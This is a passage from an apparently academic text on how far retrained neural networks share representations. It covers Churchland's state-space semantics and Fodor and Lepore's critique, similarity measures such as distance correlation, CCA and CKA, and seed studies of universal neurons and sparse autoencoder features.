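Churchland therefore needs to explain when two dimensions mean the same thing. But this is "just the old semantic identity problem back again", according to a passage from the book quoted in Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998).

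One way out is to say that the axes have no meaning of their own and that a state gets its content from its relations to all the other states. This leads to semantic holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on all the others. What someone means by "dog" would then depend on what they mean by "lightbulb". Fodor and Lepore think this is intolerable, because any difference between two minds would make all their thoughts differ in content, and no two people would ever share a thought.

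Churchland nevertheless adopted this solution in 1998. He accepted that content depends on relations within the space, but held that two spaces can have similar relations even if their axes have nothing in common. He averaged the activation points for each category a network had learned to get that category's prototype, then joined the prototypes with straight lines to make a solid shape. He imagined two networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. The four prototypes lie in different places in the two activation spaces, but they form the same shape, and rotating one shape makes it fit the other.

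This drops the fourth premise's requirement that the dimensions match. It also replaces the all-or-nothing sameness of the second and third premises with degrees of similarity, a change that Fodor and Lepore later attacked.

### Correlating two lists of distances

Churchland suggested a formula for comparing two such shapes, but relied on a method by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell that had experiments behind it. One shows the same $m$ inputs to both networks and records the hidden activation vectors. In each network, one then measures the straight-line distance between the vectors for every pair of inputs, which gives a list of $m(m-1)/2$ distances. The similarity of the two networks is the correlation between their lists $d$ and $e$:

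$$r = \frac{\sum_k (d_k - \bar d)(e_k - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (d_k - \bar d)^2}\sqrt{\sum_k (e_k - \bar e)^2}}$$

where $\bar d$ and $\bar e$ are the averages of the lists. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a set of points leaves the distances between them as they were, and enlarging the whole set leaves the correlation as it was. The two layers can have different numbers of units, because the method never pairs up their axes.

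With four inputs, the exclusive-or networks have six distances each:

| Pair of inputs | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | $\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 0 | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and A′ have the same list, so their correlation is 1. For A and B, both averages are $(4+\sqrt2)/6$, and six times the square of that is 4.8856. The products of corresponding distances add up to 4 and the squares in each list add up to 6, so

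$$r = \frac{4 - 4.8856}{6 - 4.8856} \approx -0.79$$

All three networks compute exclusive-or, but the correlation is perfect for one pair of networks and strongly negative for another. There are only six distances, one for each pair of inputs, so the two on which A and B disagree outweigh the four on which they agree.

Churchland's formula gives a different result. For each line in the shape, it divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, then averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. If one treats the four inputs as prototypes, four of the six lines in A and B contribute 0 and the other two contribute 1, so the similarity is $1 - 2/6$, or about 0.67. A shape and a copy twice its size would get the same score, since every line would contribute 1/3. Townsend tried both methods on his own networks, found that they can give different results, and preferred Laakso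 and Cottrell's because it responds better to differences in arrangement.

### Twenty colour networks and their successors

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data recorded how much light each of 627 samples reflects at different wavelengths. In their first experiment they encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding gave 12 readings from across the spectrum as numbers between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding wrote each reading as eight binary digits, and the "Gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five input units as a bell-shaped bump. The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, as three digits. The number still carried information about colour because the list was in order of colour.

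For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were always above 0.87. Correlations across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were above 0.8, and those with the sequential encoding were somewhat lower. The agreement across encodings is less impressive because the real and Gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other and about 0.6 with the binary inputs.

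A second experiment used all 61 readings for the real encoding, a variant of the sequential encoding, and between one and ten hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the rest, networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.934 under either encoding. The correlation between a hidden layer and its inputs averaged only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers were not just copying their inputs.

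Laakso and Cottrell also trained ten more networks for each encoding, all with five hidden units, so networks with the same encoding differed only in their random seed. Their average correlations were 0.929 and 0.944, so the seed made little difference to the overall pattern of distances in this experiment.

The encoding, however, made a large difference. Networks trained on the real encoding correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on the sequential one. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained these networks for less time than those in the first experiment. They may be right, but they did not test this. They conclude only that creatures with different senses *may* represent the world alike if they sort it into the same categories. The low correlation suggests that sharing categories does not guarantee similar representations.

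According to Townsend, their longer paper of 2000 reported correlations above 0.9 between networks with the same encoding. Townsend repeated all the experiments and got similar results.

### When the colours agree and the faces do not

Townsend suspected that one overall correlation could hide important differences. In Churchland's theory, the arrangement of the prototypes has a special role. The arrangement of points within a category also has meaning, since a point far from the prototype represents an unusual member. So Townsend calculated three correlations for each pair of networks: one over all inputs, one over the prototypes only, and one over the inputs within each category, averaged across categories.

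He then trained several hundred small networks with one hidden layer. Some sorted colour samples by hue, lightness or saturation. Others identified people in two sets of photographs, one of 10 people and one of 15. The figures are averages over all pairs of networks in a group.

| Task | Hidden units | All inputs | Prototypes | Within categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, 5 categories | 2 to 25 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
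| Lightness, 8 categories | 2 to 25 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Saturation, 7 categories | 5 to 25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Faces, 10 people | 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Faces, 15 people | 80 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Faces, 10 people | 5 to 25 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Faces, 15 people | 5 to 25 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The small face networks identified people accurately, and they look similar by Laakso and Cottrell's measure. But the arrangement of people in one network was almost unrelated to the arrangement in another.

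A calculation shows how both can be true. The first set has eight pictures of each of 10 people, which makes 3,160 pairs of pictures, 280 of them of the same person. Suppose each network puts all the pictures of one person at a single point and keeps different people apart, at distances that vary by about 15% around their average. Even if these distances were unrelated across the two networks, the correlation over all pairs would be about 0.8, because both networks put pictures of the same person together. A high overall correlation may therefore show only that two networks sort their inputs into the same categories, which was already clear from their outputs.

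Townsend's figures for colour prototypes make the same explanation unlikely for Laakso and Cottrell's colour results, since networks of many sizes agreed on how the categories were arranged relative to one another. This arrangement also closely matched the Munsell system, a standard way of ordering colours by how they look to people. Networks trained on the same samples to judge different aspects of colour had correlations between 0.07 and 0.57, so the arrangement depended on the task as well as the data.

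The disagreement among the small face networks may come from differences in size as well as in starting weights, because Townsend's groups mix networks with 5 to 25 hidden units. Size did not vary within the groups of 80-unit networks, and their arrangement of the people was fairly stable, with correlations just above 0.8. Townsend suggests that the small networks may have lacked the capacity to learn relations that the task did not require. Limited capacity can't fully explain the disagreement, though, since equally small colour networks agreed. Colours have an order that a network can learn, because lightness and saturation are scales and hues shade into one another, whereas the labels in the face task treat any two people as equally different.

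Even where the face networks agreed, their agreement may have little to do with what people would call resemblance. Townsend looked at which people an 80-unit network placed closest together and furthest apart, and found it unclear whether human judges would agree. Churchland had illustrated his theory with a face network that neatly separated men and women into different regions. According to Townsend, that network's hidden layer first learned to compress and reproduce the photographs without labels, and its designers trained the output weights to report names and gender only afterwards. The hidden layer must therefore already have arranged the faces so that the output units could tell men from women. Townsend's own 80-unit networks, which learned only to identify people, did not necessarily group them by gender.

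### Similar brain states and similar thoughts

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge". Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had not defined similarity of content, and that it would not be enough even if he could define it.

Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity isn't enough for the jobs a theory of meaning has to do. One job is to specify when a sentence is true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory that substituted one for the other would get the truth of the sentence wrong. Another job is to explain how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence. This requires a word to contribute the same thing wherever it occurs, which similarity does not guarantee. "Cat" is similar in meaning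 to "leopard", since both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions, since both are dangerous, but nothing in a sentence about an explosion is similar in meaning to "cat". Fodor and Lepore think similarity is inadequate for translation for the same reason, since a finite set of rules can translate infinitely many sentences only by building them up from their parts.

The remaining task is to explain what people do. Someone who wants a diamond and believes she can get one only at a certain shop will try to go there. The explanation works because the desire and the belief are about the same thing. Imitation diamonds are made to be as similar to diamonds as possible, yet she may not want one at all. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a tiger in it can look much like one without, and that animals have minds partly to tell the two apart.

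Correlation has the weakness they describe. If networks 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.93, and so do networks 2 and 3, the correlation between 1 and 3 can be as low as 0.73. In a longer chain of networks, each very similar to the next, the first and last could have nothing in common. Churchland can answer one part of the objection, that things are only ever similar in some respect, because Laakso and Cottrell's measure compares networks in an exactly defined respect, the relative distances between their responses to a given set of inputs. He could also deny that communication needs identical contents and say that people understand one another to varying degrees. Fodor and Lepore expected him to reply that his theory was never meant to do the traditional jobs, and compared this to selling "a pig in a poke".

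Fodor and Lepore also argue that Churchland confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as being heavy or being red, whereas each dimension of a neural space is how strongly one neuron is firing. In their view, Laakso and Cottrell had shown at best how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore liken this to asking how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers, which is a fair question but has nothing to do with meaning. Churchland would still have to show that similar brain states go with similar thoughts, and they could find no argument for this in his work.

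Fodor and Lepore also give a counterexample. Suppose one person's concept of a rock is a position on three dimensions, hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Another person's space adds a fourth, for how alive a thing is, and this person thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The two agree on all the dimensions they share, but they hardly have the same concept of a rock. This example works against a passage where Churchland spoke of finding a smaller space inside a larger one. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell, whose method uses all the dimensions. The fourth dimension changes the distances between rocks and other things in the second person's space, and a large enough change will lower the correlation between the two people's distances.

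The exclusive-or networks make a better counterexample. In both A and B, the hidden states form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1, and two of the four inputs share the corner at the right angle (01 and 10 in A, 00 and 11 in B). If one compared the shapes without knowing which input produced which point, they would fit perfectly, but each input whose answer is 1 would be matched with one whose answer is 0, so geometry alone cannot determine the content here. The correlation is −0.79 instead of 1 only because the method uses the inputs as labels.

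Churchland thought that two shapes would generally fit together in only one way, which would make the labels unnecessary. A shape with many corners and no symmetry gives fewer chances for a false fit than a triangle. Townsend reports that Raizada and Connolly (2012) tried something like this with brain scans. They recorded the brain activity of six people who were seeing things from eight categories, hid the labels for one person, and tried every way of assigning them to find the one that best fitted that person's pattern of similarities to the average of the others'. This gave the right label in 44 of 48 cases. But it shows only that people's geometries are alike enough to recover the labels. Someone who holds that a state's content comes from its causal link to the things that produce it can accept the result. Fodor and Lepore ask why Churchland doesn't take that view himself, since he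 already relies on such links to give meaning to the dimensions.

Shea offers Churchland a way to combine the two. He takes the bearers of content to be clusters of points in activation space, which he identifies by where a network's correctly classified inputs fall. Two networks with different weights and different numbers of units can then have the *same* contents, which avoids the objection that similarity is too weak. Townsend notes that Shea gives no importance to the distances between clusters, and argues that the colour networks are evidence against his view, because their distances are consistent across networks and match the order of the colours. The small face networks fit Shea's view better. They all perform their task with the same clusters in unrelated arrangements, so the arrangement can hardly explain their shared success. On both approaches, A and B have different contents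 because they group different inputs together.

Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a more practical objection in 2003. Laakso and Cottrell's method requires both networks to receive the same inputs, but people learn the same concepts from different examples, as children do when they learn "dog" from different dogs. Townsend replies that one can compare prototypes instead, since each network can have its own examples of a category. He tested this on two groups of colour networks that had learned from different but overlapping data. One group's data had 61 readings per sample and five hues, and the other's had 421 readings per sample and ten hues. On the five hues they shared, the prototypes had an average correlation of 0.90.

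That removes the need for identical examples, but we still have to know that "red" in one network corresponds to "red" in the other. Townsend could tell from the output labels. For two people, we would have to find out from what they say and do, or from what in the world produces the state. Fodor and Lepore's question about dimensions therefore applies to categories too, though in a milder form, because it is easier to check whether two people apply a word to the same things than whether two neurons have the same meaning.

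### Whether the weights represent anything

Training changes a network's weights, and these persist from one input to the next while the activations vary. One might therefore expect the weights to hold whatever knowledge the network has. In *How do connectionist networks compute?*, O'Brien and Opie (2006) argue that the weights do represent, and they support this by analysing a series of simulated networks.

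Townsend reports that they first correlated the hidden-layer weights of different colour networks directly and found only random values. This is to be expected, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary.

O'Brien and Opie then examined what they call a hidden unit's fan-in, the list of all the weights that lead into it. In a colour network with 61 inputs, the fan-in has one weight per wavelength, so one can plot it as a curve and compare it with the reflectance curve of a colour. They did this for networks that had learned to tell red, green and blue apart using three hidden units. In the example they show, each of the three fan-ins had much the same shape as the average reflectance curve for one of the colours.

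They explain the resemblance by how a unit works. Its weighted sum tends to be large when the inputs are high where the weights are high, so the fan-in acts as a filter for inputs of a particular shape. The hidden layer's activations show how well a sample fits each filter. On this account, the weights represent the colours by resembling them, just as the arrangement of the activations does.

This way of comparing weights improves on the direct one because it ignores the order of the units. The fan-ins of A and A′ are identical as sets, and those of B are different. But a fan-in leaves out the bias, so it doesn't always determine what a unit responds to. Both hidden units of A have the fan-in (1, 1), yet they detect different things because their biases differ.

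Townsend tested the idea on networks that had learned five colours instead of three. In two networks with five hidden units, some fan-ins resembled the curve of a colour and others did not. In networks with two, three, four or 25 hidden units, he could see no clear resemblance, and some fan-ins had quite erratic shapes. O'Brien and Opie's example had one hidden unit for each colour, which may be a special case where each unit can specialise in one colour.

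These comparisons were made by eye on a handful of networks, so they don't rule out that the weights represent colours in some less obvious way. Townsend suggests that the curves of the colours may be spread over many fan-ins in complicated combinations. That would fit Guth and colleagues' rainbow model, in which a layer's weights come from the same distribution in two runs but the individual units differ.

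## How alike the representations of retrained networks are

Laakso and Cottrell compared networks by the distances between activation vectors within each network and found that the seed made little difference. Researchers who compare single units, or small groups of units, usually find much less agreement. Both results can be right, because the methods are insensitive to different changes in a layer.

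### Matching single units

The strictest test is whether each unit in one run has a counterpart in the other. It involves showing both networks the same inputs and correlating the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other. The correlations don't depend on the order of the units, or on the average or scale of a unit's activations. Each hidden unit of A has a correlation of 1 with a unit of A′, while no correlation between the units of A and B is above 1/3.

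Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, ran this test on four image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. The classifiers' accuracy ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%. Some of their units had almost perfect counterparts and others had none. In the first of five convolutional layers, where each unit applies one small filter across the whole picture, 17% of one network's units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. In the next four layers the figures were 37%, 63%, 92% and 75%. Correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which picks up any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best matches in the first layer stayed the same.

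For language models, the share of matching units looks smaller still. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five medium-sized versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) through all five. For each neuron, meaning a unit in the feed-forward layers, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other models. As a baseline, they mixed the neurons of each layer at random and found the neuron's best correlation with any of the mixtures. A neuron counted as universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other four models, was more than 0.5 above its baseline. Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 passed (about 1.3%). The figure was 1.26% for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 4.16% for the small version of GPT-2.

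These percentages depend on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that no threshold is principled. Their test is also stricter than Li and colleagues' because it subtracts the baseline. If two layers contain the same information but spread it over their neurons differently, a neuron in one may correlate with a random mixture of the other's neurons about as well as with any single neuron. Subtracting the baseline removes that kind of agreement and leaves only what is specific to single neurons. So the 1.3% doesn't mean that the other 98.7% of the layer's content is unique to one seed.

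Most of the universal neurons are inactive on nearly all text and fire strongly on the rest, and they tend to have a clear meaning. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, another fires in medical texts, and another makes the model less likely to predict a year. The activations of the remaining neurons roughly follow a normal distribution, as a sum of many unrelated signals would.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. These neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them stayed universal at later stages. Disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse, which is some evidence that the neurons the runs share matter to performance. But Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have unusually large weights, and disabling neurons with large weights would probably do damage whether or not they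 recur across runs.

### Matching groups of units

Two runs might learn the same thing but divide it among their units differently. Li and colleagues suggest that one network could use six units to represent human faces where another uses five, so that one-to-one matching leaves a unit with no partner. To test this, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Predicting one unit took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They then clustered the weights and found small matching groups of units, such as four in one network and four in the other that seemed to span the same four-dimensional space.

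Li and colleagues conclude that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the axes within them. Their evidence comes mainly from the first two layers. In the other three layers, the prediction error was between 0.43 and 0.48 even without a penalty, hardly lower than with the heaviest penalty they tried. They could not tell whether the networks had learned different things in those layers or the mapping had trained badly.

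Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, gave the idea an exact definition. A unit $v$ has an activation for each of $d$ inputs, and these form a vector $z_v$. The span of a group of units is the set of all weighted sums of their vectors. A group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other match to within $\epsilon$ if

$$\text{dist}(z_x, \text{span}(z_Y)) \le \epsilon \|z_x\| \quad \text{and} \quad \text{dist}(z_y, \text{span}(z_X)) \le \epsilon \|z_y\|$$

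for every $x$ in $X$ and every $y$ in $Y$. When $\epsilon$ is 0, the two groups have exactly the same span. The reason for using spans is that the next layer receives weighted sums of activations, so whatever it could read from $X$ it could also read from $Y$.

An algorithm finds the largest match by starting with all the units in both layers and repeatedly removing any unit that the other network's remaining units cannot reproduce, until none are left to remove. The share of units left is the similarity of the two layers. Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of architecture and dataset. In most convolutional layers the similarity was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers close to the input or output were more similar, but Wang and colleagues attributed this to the networks having the same inputs and the same correct answers. Even in those layers,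 they found very few small groups that matched.

They were unsure whether this meant that the networks had learned completely different representations or that subspace matching was the wrong measure. The exclusive-or networks suggest that the measure is at least part of the problem. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the hidden units of A have the activation vectors (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and those of B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). No unit in either network is a weighted sum of units in the other, so the algorithm discards them all and the similarity is 0. Yet subtracting A's second vector from its first gives (0, 1, 1, 0), and so does adding B's two vectors. This vector is exclusive-or, which is all the output unit needs. Both hidden layers contain it, but only as a combination of units, and the algorithm misses it because it matches only groups of whole units.

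An older statistical method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), does find such directions. It computes a weighted sum of units in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For A and B, the first correlation is 1, because the networks share a direction, and the second is 0. The average of the squared correlations, a common summary, is 0.5.

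### Matching the geometry

CCA gives the same score after any reversible linear mixing of a layer's units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that any measure with this property is useless for wide layers. Once two layers have as many independent units as there are test inputs, linear mixing of either layer's units can reproduce any pattern of activations over those inputs, so the score is the same whatever the networks have learned. With the four exclusive-or inputs, three independent hidden units would be enough for CCA to give any two networks a perfect score, because subtracting each unit's average leaves only three independent directions.

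They also object that reversible mixing can stretch a faint direction until it is as large as the main ones. A direction's size matters because gradient descent learns large directions faster, and networks with different initialisations tend to agree on their largest directions. Kornblith and colleagues therefore chose centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that stays the same when a layer is rotated or enlarged uniformly, but changes when it is stretched in only some directions.

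Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row for each input and one column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average, and let $Y$ be the same for the other network. Write $\|M\|_F$ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix $M$. Then linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, up to a constant factor that cancels. It also equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which hold the inner products between each network's representations of the inputs. CKA therefore compares the geometry of the two sets of representations. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between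 those two matrices, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

With $X$ from A and $Y$ from B, the three products are

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ 0.25 & -0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries add up to 1.25, 1.25 and 0.25, so the CKA of A and B is $0.25/1.25 = 0.20$. For A and A′, swapping the columns only rearranges the entries, so the numerator is also 1.25 and the CKA is 1. The angular version that Kwok and colleagues used is the angle whose cosine is CKA, which is about 78° for A and B.

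CKA is lower than CCA here because it gives more weight to directions with more variance. The exclusive-or direction accounts for only a third of the variance in each hidden layer. The other two thirds lie along unrelated directions, one separating 00 from 11 in A and the other separating 01 from 10 in B.

| Measure | Changes to a layer that leave the score as it was | A and A′ | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
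| Best correlation for each unit of A | Reordering units; shifting or enlarging any unit | 1 and 1 | 0.33 and −0.33 |
| Exact subspace match | Reordering units; enlarging any unit | 1 | 0 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | Shifts; any reversible linear mixing of the units | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections; enlarging the whole layer | 1 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of distances | Shifts, rotations, reflections; enlarging the whole layer | 1 | −0.79 |

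Kornblith and colleagues report that they could use CKA to match corresponding layers in networks with different initialisations, where earlier measures had failed. They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations, which fits Guth and colleagues' later results. But corresponding layers can still differ a good deal, because matching them only requires that they resemble each other more than other pairs do.

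Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. They measured how much of the variance in one network's distances between pictures another network's distances could explain. The networks performed about equally well but differed substantially in their middle and higher layers. The disagreement came mostly from how each network arranged individual pictures within a category, rather than from the average positions of the categories. Townsend's colour networks mostly show the same pattern, but his small face networks do not.

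Mehrer and colleagues advised neuroscientists who use a single trained network as a model of the brain to use groups of networks instead. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) is one recent study that does so. It trains ten language models for each of three training objectives and, within each objective, correlates the models' distances over all 45 pairs of runs. It also repeats the comparison with brain scans for every run, which would reveal any result peculiar to one seed.

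Other recent comparisons of language models have found large-scale agreement, though mostly in small models or with indirect tests. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens according to how strongly the parts of a small model respond to slight shifts in the data. The maps from four seeds had similar overall shapes, which the paper calls an "astonishing degree of universality". One group of tokens, the "spacing fin", developed differently across seeds. As the fin formed, some tokens broke away from the main body of the map with two of the seeds but not with the other two. The researchers had studied only the first seed closely and did not know why.

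*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports very similar CKA patterns for three seeds, but this is weaker evidence of similar representations than it sounds. Each pattern shows which layers within one model resemble each other, and the paper compares these patterns across runs. Two models could have the same pattern and still represent their inputs quite differently. The runs also started from transformer blocks already trained on formal derivations, so less depended on the seed.

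How alike the representations are probably also depends on the stage of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared predictions rather than representations. The predictions of models with different seeds became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly became more alike again. The smaller models never reached the last phase.

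### What a high score can hide

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that similar geometry is poor evidence of similar mechanisms. Representational similarity analysis is neuroscientists' name for comparing lists of distances, as Laakso and Cottrell did. Dujmović and colleagues point out that systems that work differently can get a high score when the test stimuli have confounded properties, and that the score can change with the choice of stimuli.

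A small example shows both problems. Suppose one network has a hidden unit that turns on for squares and off for circles, and another has a unit that turns on for red things and off for blue ones. If every test picture is a red square or a blue circle, the two units always agree and the CKA is 1. If all four combinations appear equally often, the units are uncorrelated and the CKA is 0. Networks retrained on the same data can have this problem too. If colour and shape always go together in that data, one run may rely on colour and another on shape, and a test set from the same source won't reveal the difference.

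CKA can also hide a difference that is present in the test data. Imagine two layers of two units each. The first unit has a variance of 1 and is the same in both networks, while the second has a variance of $v$, is uncorrelated with the first, and has nothing to do with its counterpart in the other network. The formula gives

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1}{1 + v^2}$$

For $v = 0.1$ this is 0.99. The second unit differs completely between the networks, but this lowers the score by only 0.01. The networks' outputs may still depend on that unit if the output layer gives it a large weight.

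One can reply that similarity scores are not meant to describe mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between networks that compute the same function, compute it by the same steps, contain similar information, or have individual components with the same job. CKA is evidence about the information, so the objection applies only when someone uses CKA to draw conclusions about the steps. Kornblith and colleagues add that distances in activation space are worth measuring in their own right, because methods that generate or restyle pictures work well when they aim to match those distances. The confounding in the example comes from the test pictures, and an experimenter can fix it by including blue squares and red circles.

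Another reply is to check whether one network can use the other's representation. Model stitching tests this by feeding the output of one network's lower layers into another's upper layers through a trained linear map. Gurnee and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which stitched networks lost little performance, which suggests that their representations were similar. Stitching avoids the problem of small but important directions, since the combined network would fail without them. But it doesn't show that two networks work in the same way. A and B stitch together perfectly, although they use different hidden features. Subtracting A's second hidden unit from its first and feeding the result into B's output unit gives the correct answer every time.

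Two networks can score low on a strict similarity measure because they divide information differently among their units, or high on a lenient one because of the inputs chosen. The results of Li, Wang, Kornblith, Mehrer and their colleagues are consistent with retrained image classifiers sharing their main directions and the rough layout of their categories, but differing in their units, their weaker directions and where they place individual images.

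### When the seed belongs to the measuring instrument

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for more meaningful parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activation vectors of a first. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

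where $\sigma$ sets most of the entries of $z$ to zero. Training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. The vector $z$ has many more entries than $h$, but only a few are active at once, so the autoencoder describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry of $z$, together with its direction, is a feature. In the widely used TopK version, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

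An autoencoder has its own random starting weights. When two autoencoders train on the same language model with different seeds, any difference between their features comes from the autoencoders, because the model is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this with Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Both autoencoders had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. An algorithm then paired up their features to make the average similarity as high as possible, once comparing the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and once the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (an angle of about 46° or less). Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are practically never that similar.

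Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared only 30% of their 131,072 features.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose infer that any single run misses some interpretable features, and that a dictionary usefully divides up activation space rather than listing the features the model "truly" uses. Being easy to interpret does not prove that a feature belongs to the model, because even autoencoders trained on untrained transformers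 can give features with plausible descriptions, according to a later paper by Gerasimov and colleagues.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier described its training as robust to the seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU autoencoders, which encourage sparsity with a penalty instead of keeping a fixed number of features active. They too found more overlap with ReLU autoencoders. The overlap fell when they enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training.

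Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. For each feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the others had a feature in nearly the same direction. On average, about 75% of the others did. Many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between.

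The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and responded more often to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they were active.

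The directions of the unstable features were concentrated in a region of activation space with fewer effective dimensions, and this region was much the same for every seed, so the features were not mere noise. If a model stores something in a plane instead of along a line, many different pairs of directions can span the plane equally well, and the seed may determine which pair an autoencoder learns. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the units of image classifiers in 2015, when they found that networks shared subspaces but had different axes within them.

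Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that Paulo and Belrose had doubted. They assume that a model builds every representation from a fixed stock of atomic features, using only a few at a time, and prove that a good enough dictionary will recover the most common ones. If $p_j$ is the frequency of the $j$-th most common feature, a dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ whenever

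$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. A feature is safe, in other words, if it is common enough compared with all the features that don't fit into the dictionary. Rarer features have no such guarantee, so different seeds could fill the remaining places differently.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a Gemini model that turns texts into vectors. They matched only the directions in $W_{\text{dec}}$, a less strict condition than Paulo and Belrose's.

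| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Share with a match for another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |

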